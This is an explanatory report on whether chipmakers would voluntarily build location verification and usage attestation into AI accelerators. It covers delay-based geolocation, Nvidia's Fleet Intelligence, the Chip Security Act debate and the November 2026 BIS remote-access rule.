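# Why Chipmakers Might Build Location Checks and Usage Attestation into AI Chips Without Being Ordered To

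## Location verification, usage attestation and what counts as voluntary

Location verification lets someone other than the holder of an AI chip check where the chip is, and usage attestation lets them check what it computes. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. Smugglers have evaded those restrictions, so officials and researchers have looked for ways to trace chips after their sale. Some researchers are also considering future treaties under which states would limit the training of powerful AI systems and would want evidence that other states comply. Both checks are governance features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or accompanying software that let an outsider check or limit where or how people use the chip. No US statute required such features in early December 2026. Chipmakers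 can still build them voluntarily, but people who study the subject disagree about whether commercial interest alone is enough reason to do so.

### Who makes, sells and licenses the chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI arithmetic, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a name that dates from their original use in video games). Nvidia names each generation after a scientist, and the relevant ones here are Ampere, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200 models), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia and its rival AMD design their chips and pay contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

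Several other firms stand between a chip's designer and the data center where it runs. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. Still others buy through a few large distributors, which sell to many small, scattered resellers. Many buyers then rent the chips out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this as part of a much larger business, while neoclouds such as Lambda do little else. The designer may therefore not know who owns a chip, and the owner may know little about the person using it, who may be on another continent.

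An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants these licences for chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS rules divide chips into those that need a regular licence, those that qualify for a licence exception, and those that BIS does not control. Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination and the type of buyer. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. Much of the appeal of remote checks is that BIS has few inspectors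 to look for diversion.

### Distance from delay

Satellite positioning suits data centres badly. The chips sit indoors among metal racks, where GPS signals may not reach, and GPS is easy to fake: one research team built a working spoofer for about $200. That example comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They also distrust methods that rely on internet addresses or nearby Wi-Fi networks. They recommend measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message, in four steps:

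1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number (a nonce) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its own hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. Software converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

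The random number stops the holder from preparing an answer in advance, and the key stops another machine placed next to the landmark from answering in the chip's place.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel out and back, so:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

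If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark, because a signal in fibre can cover a round trip of at most 2,000 km in that time. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that radius, whether the delay comes from a longer cable, a congested router or the time the chip took to compute its signature.

The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. The holder of a chip can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send it early, because the signature depends on a number that has not yet arrived. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper from a company that sells location checks, uses the example of a landmark in Singapore and a chip that its owner says is in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 3 milliseconds.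 A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, takes at least 26. If the landmark receives a valid answer in 6 milliseconds, the chip is not in China. If the answer takes 40, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection. Because a slow reply doesn't show which, honest owners with bad connections may have to prove their chips' location some other way.

GeoComply is right that it is physically impossible to make a chip look closer than it is, provided that the signal travels by fibre and the verifier assumes the full speed of light in fibre. Radio and satellite signals travel at closer to 300 km per millisecond, and at that speed a 10-millisecond reply could come from 1,500 km away. A cautious verifier could use the higher speed, which no signal can exceed, but IAPS found in modest trials with real ping times that nearby chips might then fail the test in more than half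 of cases. A verifier could instead shrink the circle to allow for normal internet congestion, but a smuggler with a private fibre line avoids that congestion, so the chip will seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald therefore list private fibre lines among the ways to evade the method.

Location verification can only narrow a chip's position to a region, the area where the circles drawn around each landmark overlap. Internet traffic also takes detours, which can make the circles too wide. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. A landmark timing such a message would draw its circle thousands of kilometres too wide. Estimates of precision vary with the number of landmarks and the algorithm. IAPS gives a range from about 10 km to 1,000 km, while the Foundation for American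 Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median error at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

Export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in, though, so the coarseness of location checks matters less for enforcing them. IAPS considers it easier to show that a chip is not in a restricted country than to find a chip that could be anywhere, and thinks the easier check is worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Places near a restricted border remain difficult: Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Adding landmarks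 would not close two other gaps. An unplugged chip cannot respond to a location check, so smugglers can divert it in transit undetected, at least until someone plugs it in. A chip in its permitted location may also be doing work for a customer in a country to which the owner could not lawfully have shipped it.

### Attestation, and what usage attestation would add

The signature in the timing exchange comes from a more general mechanism called attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. Each chip receives its own private key during manufacture. The chipmaker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which can be verified using a higher certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that the chipmaker publishes. Anyone who trusts the root can check this chain to confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

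The statement contains measurements, which are hashes, or short fingerprints, of the chip's firmware and settings. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one bit of what it covers. The chip adds the verifier's random number to the measurements and signs the whole. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the chipmaker has not revoked the certificate, and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values. Nvidia calls these lists Reference Integrity Manifests and runs an online service that makes the comparison. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result contains the random number, a series of true-or-false entries on the driver and firmware, and one overall verdict.

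A statement signed with a chip's key is much harder to fake than a label. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro of sending servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers. The replicas could not have signed anything because they had no key.

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's data and code from the owner of the machine they run on. A company that rents GPUs wants proof that this protection is on before it uploads anything valuable. Reusing the mechanism for export control would still mean depending on Nvidia. Intel runs a competing verification service, and its local verifier can check evidence from an Nvidia GPU, but Intel still fetches the manifests and the certificate status from Nvidia. A regulator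 would face the same dependence, which is one reason the chipmaker's willingness matters so much. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to avoid relying on attestation keys, which someone with physical access to a chip might extract. They recognise individual GPUs by hardware quirks and re-identified up to 100% of them, though only in small tests.

Firmware attestation doesn't show what work a chip is doing. A GPU could return the same signed statement whether it was training a language model, simulating proteins or sitting idle. Usage attestation would add how much computation the chip performed over some period, or whether that computation was of a particular kind, such as a large training run. The hard part is doing this without exposing the customer's data or model to the verifier, while also preventing the customer from cheating. *Open Problems in Technical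 AI Governance* (2024) still listed as unanswered whether protected areas inside a processor could reliably attest to the data it handles, and how anyone could verify computing use without such areas.

Researchers have since proposed two broad types of design. One puts the checking next to the accelerator. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), for example, is a proposal for a secure processor attached to the chip that could apply agreed rules to the chip's work. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, a regulator who could trust a strong version to make the chip follow the rules anywhere would care less where the chip was. The other type leaves the chip unchanged and monitors its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) reviews schemes that tap the cables or cap the bandwidth between machines, and its own method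 works at the single link between a data centre and the outside world.

In December 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations were on sale with attestation of identity and firmware. Delay-based location verification had been tested in a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and had then appeared in Nvidia's own software. Usage attestation was still a proposal, and no accelerator on the market offered it.

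### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free service for monitoring a customer's GPUs, and most of it has nothing to do with export control. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, creates a token in an Nvidia account and enrols the machine with one command. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the server should appear on a dashboard within one to five minutes. The agent then sends readings of temperature, power, memory use, utilisation and errors, which let the operator spot a GPU that is overheating or about to fail, or a group of idle machines. The agent only reads data, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

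Once a day, or on demand, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, while Hopper GPUs get just the monitoring. Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity measurements. The rest of the data, including the utilisation figures, is ordinary telemetry from software on a computer that the customer controls, so it is not usage attestation.

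Nvidia has published less about the location check. Reuters reported in December 2025, in a story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, together with the GPU's confidential-computing functions, to indicate which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official compared the precision to that of other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) gave a similar account of telemetry combined with latency. The user guide mentions only "compute zones", groups such as a data centre, state or country to which the customer assigns machines by hand. Only the delay measurement could test whether a machine is where the customer says it is.

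The customer can also opt out. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, gives a one-line command that deletes the stored credentials. The agent then sends nothing until someone enrols it again, while the GPU keeps working as before. Anyone relying on Fleet Intelligence to counter smuggling therefore has to notice when a machine stops reporting and have some leverage over its owner.

### Reporting and remote disabling

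Fleet Intelligence only reports information, and people decide what to do about it. Remote disabling, which critics call a kill switch, is the power to stop or slow a chip from a distance. With region locking, a chip shuts down if nobody can verify its location. IAPS mentions a milder version that slows data exchange between chips until the owner explains an anomaly, which would hurt large training runs most. Under offline licensing, a chip runs for a set amount of work and then needs a fresh signed permit to continue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers two possibilities under location verification. An outside authority might learn where a chip is and then act, or the chip might work out its own position and restrict itself.

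Public argument about chip tracking often confuses reporting functions with disabling functions, which are quite different for a buyer. A report can lead to an investigation or a refused order, while a disabling function could let a foreign government or an attacker halt a data centre in the middle of a job. Nvidia has taken opposite positions on them. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported, and four months later it announced the monitoring software. Supporters of mandatory location checks make the same distinction. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported advanced chips, contains a clause against reading it as a demand for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which CAIS Action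 Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes in the bill's defence. Nvidia's position on either function is therefore poor evidence of whether it would accept the other.

### Degrees of voluntariness

"Voluntary" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who makes the decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What refusal costs the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer opts in | The customer | Nothing | Fleet Intelligence as Nvidia announced it in December 2025 |
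| Condition of sale | The chipmaker | Access to that maker's chips | Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for non-US neoclouds |
| Condition of a licence | BIS | The shipment | A location check that BIS attaches to an export approval |
| Statute | Congress | Any lawful purchase of the chips the law covers | The Chip Security Act, if it passes |

A measure can also be voluntary for the chipmaker but not for its customers, as when Nvidia makes Fleet Intelligence a condition for neoclouds outside the United States. The condition's practical effect is still unclear because, according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chip generations covered or specified a penalty for operators who decline.

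Some real cases also don't fit a single row. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers win approval for GPUs. BIS had not ordered it to, but the firm's motive was the prospect of a licence. A chipmaker that tightens its terms while Congress debates a mandate is in a similar position.

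Most of the dispute concerns opt-in features and features required as a condition of sale, because once BIS or Congress requires a feature, the chipmaker's motives no longer decide whether it exists. An opt-in check loses a chipmaker little goodwill and lets honest customers prove where their chips are, which some may value. It does little to stop smugglers, because they will not enrol. A chip's failure to report becomes suspicious only when nearly every honest owner reports. Without a law, the surest way for a chipmaker to achieve that is to make reporting a condition of sale, at the risk of losing buyers who object.

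## Four views on whether commercial interest is enough

Most of the public argument about verifying AI chips since 2025 has been about the Chip Security Act, so it has focused more on whether Congress should require location checks than on whether chipmakers would profit from them anyway. Objections that checks slow chips down or expose them to attack also apply to checks that a chipmaker offers its own customers, but objections to tracking on Washington's orders may not. Separating the two kinds of objection leaves four positions on the commercial question, and some people hold more than one. Nearly all of the argument concerns location, and usage attestation comes up mostly as something that opponents fear the bill will lead to.

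### Proof of location opens markets

The optimistic view is that chipmakers that want to sell more abroad should want to build location checks. Officials at BIS know that smugglers have bought chips in countries such as Malaysia and sent them on to China, and they can't see where a chip goes after its sale. On this view, they hold back some sales to honest buyers as a precaution, and could approve more of those sales if chipmakers could show where their chips were. The checks would also cost little to build.

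On June 18, 2026, six companies made this case to the leaders of Congress in a letter supporting the bill. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals", bigger deals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The signers, who included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, and NBC News noted that they would probably benefit from new verification requirements. They were therefore forecasting other companies' profits, while their own would come from selling the checks. GeoComply already confirms for Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC that customers are where those firms may serve them. Its chief executive, Kip Levin, said buyers would also benefit because they could prove that they had followed the rules.

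GeoComply's paper on the bill cites finance as a precedent. The US Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions expects online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to know where their users are, and it recommends using location data to find out. GeoComply infers that chip exporters could do the same. They probably could, but the precedent is weak evidence that they would choose to, because financial firms check locations under threat of punishment. GeoComply itself says US authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars for serving people in sanctioned places.

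The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that cheap ways of locating chips already existed and had been in commercial use for years. It pointed to the H100 prototype, which a few generalist software engineers built in a few weeks with off-the-shelf tools. It also expected that a firmware update could add the check to chips Nvidia had already exported. If the foundation is right about the cost, even a modest rise in approvals would cover the chipmaker's expense.

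The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* describes a dilemma for export officials. Without verification, BIS can block exports to whole regions where smuggling is a risk, which encourages buyers there to look for Chinese alternatives, or it can approve the exports and accept that some chips will reach China. With verification, it could approve the sales and send its few inspectors to the suspicious cases. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* calls much the same idea "trusted trade" and argues that companies could show responsible behaviour without giving up speed, scale or profit.

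On this argument, a chipmaker pays for the check when it builds it, and benefits only if BIS then approves something it would otherwise have refused. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the strategy makes sense only while the US government cares about limiting China's access to chips. He thought that might not last much longer. If Washington stopped caring, a chipmaker could sell abroad without the check, and its money would have been wasted.

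It is also odd that people who think adoption pays are asking Congress to require it. One possible reason is that a law could make reporting nearly universal, which an opt-in check can't do, and could define a good check, so that officials know when to give credit for one. A less flattering reason is that a law would create customers for the six signers.

### Commercial reasons exist, but a mandate would spoil them

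The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of 80 companies, including chip designers, cloud providers and AI laboratories. Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026 that there are "valid commercial reasons for companies to pursue location verification in certain situations". But he argued in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) that a tracking mandate would give the impression that the US government was tightening its control over American AI technology.

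The argument is that foreign buyers might accept a check that a supplier proposes for business reasons but refuse the same check if Washington imposes it. Flynn calls their fears about American technology unfounded but treats them as a real commercial problem. He cites a European Union proposal to examine dependence on foreign cloud services, which he attributes to fear of a US "kill switch". US sellers have much to lose, because foreign customers accounted for about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023. If Washington imposed the checks, Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free", as Flynn put it in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*.

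That article also contains ITI's clearest objection to anything like usage attestation. A version of the bill mentioned possible "workload verification methods", and Flynn argued that even hinting at a duty to report customers' computing tasks to the US government would put off friendly governments and companies. His case is stronger here than on location, because a record of what a chip computes could expose a company's plans, while the country it is in reveals little about its user.

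In a September letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) warned about Chinese rivals selling chips without tracking and asked for a study of location verification, but mentioned no business reasons for adopting it. Flynn acknowledged such reasons in his article shortly before a House committee took up the bill in March 2026, and by June he had added the words "in certain situations". Nvidia's announcement of its monitoring software in December 2025 may have prompted ITI to start acknowledging business reasons.

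ITI's members have an interest in choosing for themselves whether to adopt the checks. Some make chips and others buy them or rent them out, and a voluntary arrangement lets each decide which checks to offer or accept, with no deadline or penalty. Flynn told the senators that delays in licensing, real or perceived, lead foreign customers to reconsider buying American. ITI therefore agrees with GeoComply that slow approvals reduce sales, but it would rather Congress addressed them by giving BIS more money, and Flynn supported an increase of $215 million.

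Flynn didn't tell the committee which situations he had in mind, so his concession is hard to assess. Checks that a few security-minded customers request could fit ITI's description and still do nothing about smuggling. The position also requires buyers to distinguish Nvidia's check from Washington's, which may be difficult when Nvidia makes a check a condition of sale while Congress debates requiring one. In either case, a Chinese competitor could call its chips tracking-free.

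### The features cost more than they bring

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has been less favourable. In a statement on March 3, 2026, its president, John Neuffer, refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). He predicted that rushing complex and costly features into law would damage global trust in American chips, and offered to explore other approaches with Congress. SIA's members have a direct interest because they would have to build the features and defend them to customers.

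Several of SIA's allies have described the drawbacks in more detail. TechNet, another trade association, expects foreign governments to see remote checks as a way for the United States to look inside their borders, even if no user data leaves the machine. They might respond by restricting American hardware or requiring locally controlled alternatives. TechNet also points out that some data centres are air-gapped, or deliberately cut off from outside networks, so their chips could not answer a distant server. It wants engineers to agree on standards before Congress writes any requirement. The bill's sponsors have tried to meet part of these objections. A June 2026 amendment from Representative Bill Huizenga (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Commerce Department explain how its rules apply in countries with data-localisation laws.

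The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed government backdoors in encryption, worries more about security than sales. Chipmakers sell the same chips to the US military, its allies and other customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check could learn where sensitive machines are, or perhaps disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The center also expects the check to need extra components, power and processing time, and even a small slowdown adds up across the thousands of chips in a large training run.

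It cites as a warning the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access mechanism the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Clipper let officials read private communications, whereas a delay-based check could be a software update that reveals only a chip's rough position. That distinction is fair on privacy, but it doesn't rule out bugs in the new software and would not apply to usage attestation.

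Other critics doubt that even accurate location data would be very useful. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving either an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. He argues that smugglers would evade the checks by rerouting signals or switching the feature off, while law-abiding firms would pay for the system and deal with its false alarms. He would rather have exporters vet their customers and watch resellers more closely.

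If officials share Hoefer's opinion of the checks, they have little reason to reward a chipmaker with licences for installing them. But officials could apply a lower standard. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, interviewed in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, considers a check useful if it gives investigators leads and makes smuggling more expensive, even though some chips will still get through.

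Part of this case is out of date, because Hoefer and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote before Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence. SIA called the mechanisms potentially infeasible three months after that announcement, but its wording referred to features on the chip, and the bill would also accept software and physical inspections. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the trade groups demand proof at global scale while opposing deployment, then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. The objections about cost and security are stronger than the one about feasibility because they would also apply to a working system.

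### Firms will not do enough without a law

The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. A chipmaker earns its money at the sale, wherever the chip ends up afterwards.
2. The harm from diversion falls mainly on US national security, and the seller bears little of it.
3. Chipmakers already know how to verify location cheaply.
4. They have still not made it a general requirement, so what they lack is motive, and a law or the near prospect of one has to provide it.

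The CAIS Action Fund says most bluntly that companies profit from every chip they sell, and quotes David Sacks, who said as White House AI czar that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The fund campaigns for the bill and has no sales at stake. In a statement to MIT Technology Review in October 2026, Nvidia called diversion "insignificant" beside the computing power that China already has at home. If Nvidia is right, location checks would prevent little harm, with or without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation suspects that companies such as Nvidia resist the checks because they fear what the checks would find.

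The main source on feasibility is Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, who is a former particle physicist and has designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing, by Foster's account, and did not respond to requests for confirmation. His claim is still plausible, because the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia describing software-based verification as "technically feasible to develop".

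Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a company that could verify location but declined might be protecting profits from diverted chips, but it might equally be worried about its customers, as ITI says, or about security.

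The bill's lead sponsors, Senator Tom Cotton and Huizenga, both Republicans, did not want to wait for Congress. In a letter that Sen. Tom Cotton's office (2026) published in March, they asked the Commerce Secretary to start requiring technical measures against diversion under his existing powers. They wrote that such measures would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind" and reach new markets. The sponsors, like the CAIS Action Fund, therefore believe both that verification benefits companies commercially and that companies must be required to adopt it. Both beliefs can be true if a company would lose some sales immediately in return for approvals that might come later or never. If the approvals were certain, it would be harder to explain why a law is necessary.

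Two other groups stress the limits of what companies have done so far. FDD Action, which campaigns for a hard line on China, argues in its *Action Alert* (2026) that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling unless technology lets companies report diversion and the law requires them to. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (May 2026), Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, noted that Nvidia already offered customers an opt-in location service and concluded, "What's missing is a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it." Nvidia's November 2026 requirement for neoclouds outside the United States partly met that demand without a statute, but it covers only one class of customer, and Nvidia can change or drop it.

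These campaigners sell neither chips nor location checks, but evidence that companies would act on their own would weaken their case for the bill. Their position is also hard to refute while the bill is pending, because they can attribute any step a chipmaker takes to the threat of legislation. Foster expects "a lot of political pressure" on the companies to check locations properly, and he plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If Nvidia tightens its terms further in 2027, Foster and ITI will each be able to explain the change in a way that fits their own view.

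### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to six questions.

- Does verification win licences? GeoComply and its allies need officials to approve more sales, or approve them sooner, for companies that can prove where their chips are. If BIS treats verified and unverified sellers alike, the main commercial reason disappears.
- Does smuggling hurt the seller? A diverted chip is still a chip that someone paid for. It may also bring investigations, tighter rules for honest customers and a worse reputation in Washington, and the balance decides whether a chipmaker wants to stop the trade.
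- Does knowing where its chips are lower a company's legal liability or raise it? Good records could show that the seller took care. A record of a chip in the wrong country would make it much harder to plead ignorance.
- Do buyers leave? ITI and TechNet predict that they would if Washington ordered the checks. How buyers respond when a supplier requires them is a separate matter, and location may bother them much less than usage.
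- What does it cost? The Foundation for American Innovation has in mind a software update by a small team, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy has in mind extra hardware, slower chips and new ways to attack them. They are partly pricing different designs.
- Would companies have moved without pressure? Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act seven months before Nvidia announced its software, so nobody has seen what a leading American chipmaker would have done with no bill in view.

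## Export licences as a reason to build verification

GeoComply and its allies predict that chipmakers able to prove where their chips are will get more export licences, and sooner. This depends on why BIS refuses licences. A location check can reduce concern that chips will end up in the wrong country, but it doesn't help an applicant whose buyer worries BIS for some other reason.

### What an official has to judge

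BIS reviews some licence applications under a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to approve. It reviews others case by case, weighing the facts of each sale. Either way, officials decide before the chips ship, so they have to guess what will happen afterwards.

A simple inequality captures the choice. Let B be what the United States gains from a sale, H the harm if someone diverts the chips, and d the official's estimate of the chance of diversion. Approval makes sense when:

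B > d × H, or d < B ÷ H

Suppose an official thinks that diversion would do 20 times as much harm as the sale does good (an invented figure). The official should refuse any sale with more than a 5% chance of diversion. A check that halves the chance from 8% to 4% turns a refusal into an approval. The official would still refuse a buyer whose chance falls from 60% to 30%, and would have approved one at 2% without the check. A chipmaker therefore gains licences only for buyers whose risk starts a little above 5%.

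A location check also produces no data until the chips are running, after the official has decided. It can still lower d beforehand, because smugglers who expect the chips to report their location have more to lose, and some may not apply at all. A chipmaker whose earlier shipments have reported from the right country for a year can also attach that record to its next application. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that accurate location reports would reduce the burden of compliance, because owners could use such records to show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers. Records take time to build up, so a chipmaker that adopts a check now should expect most of the benefit later.

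Without such information, officials fall back on broad rules, as the CAIS Action Fund complained. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also attributes these rules to gaps in what officials and exporters know. CNAS's earlier report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), warned that such broad controls may lead foreign firms to build supply chains without American parts. On this reasoning, a chipmaker that supplied the missing information ought to face narrower rules.

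### The rule of November 2026

BIS had a chance to write that reasoning into its regulations in November 2026, when it issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect while the public is still commenting on it. The rule came into force on November 19 and created two new licence requirements, one based on where chips go and the other on whom they serve.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt as long as the government receives certain reports.

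Exporters also need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the customers are companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies. The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP, BIS's measure of computing speed) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert. About 570 chips rated at 21,000 TPP would reach it. Nvidia's H200 is rated below that, so an operator would need somewhat more of them, but still few compared with the number in clusters that train large models. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold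 by spreading Chinese customers over several linked sites.

The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. The requirement departs from BIS's advice in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

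A location check is directly relevant to sales to the five countries. It is of little relevance to sales to data centres that serve Chinese companies because, as Hoefer objected, a chip's position is the same whoever is using it. To satisfy BIS, the data centre operator would need good records of its customers and their parent companies. Even usage attestation, if a chip offered it, would show what the GPU had computed but not who had paid for the work.

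The rule does not appear to give formal credit for verification. Neither BIS's summary of it nor the opening of its background section mentions location verification or attestation. Both concentrate on who owns and uses the chips, and BIS expects exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. Morrison Foerster's overview of the main changes doesn't include a credit for verification either. A Singaporean company that could prove the location of every GPU it owned would still need a licence for its next order, while an American company in Singapore that met the reporting requirements would not, even if it could prove no locations. If the finer detail of the rule does allow for verification, BIS has not publicised it, so it gives chipmakers little reason to build anything.

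Officials may still give informal credit for verification. BIS promises case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese companies, so its staff can count whatever reassures them. But a chipmaker can't plan around an official's discretion as it can around a published promise, and BIS's licensing staff may not make the final decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

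The Secretary can add countries to the list, which gives sellers another reason to reduce smuggling, since a country with few diverted chips is less likely to be added. BIS also warns of import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. But when a country stays off the list, every company selling there benefits, including those that do no checks. The incentive is therefore weak for a small chipmaker and stronger for Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question and would get most of the benefit.

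Singapore is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, which verification might help to provide. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported remarks on this by Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, two days before the rule took effect. Proof of location could be one of the terms of access, but Singapore could also offer to vet companies itself, which would require nothing from the chipmaker.

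The clearest sign of commercial demand is still that Richard Rudometkin is willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it would win approvals for International Computer Concepts' customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

His remark gives the optimistic view limited support. The promise would cost his firm little, because the tool is free. He also spoke conditionally, and nothing he told Martin suggests that BIS had offered an approval in return. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States may also take the choice away from some of his customers.

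### Earlier offers to trade verification for access

Researchers proposed rewarding verification with easier exports almost three years before the November rule. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers recommended that the Commerce Department use advance market commitments to give chip firms a commercial incentive to improve security. An advance market commitment is usually a government's promise to buy a product that hasn't been developed yet, so that firms know a market will exist. For export controls, it would be a promise that BIS will allow exports of chips that meet a published security standard. Making the promise early matters because a chipmaker pays to develop a feature years before it sells the chip.

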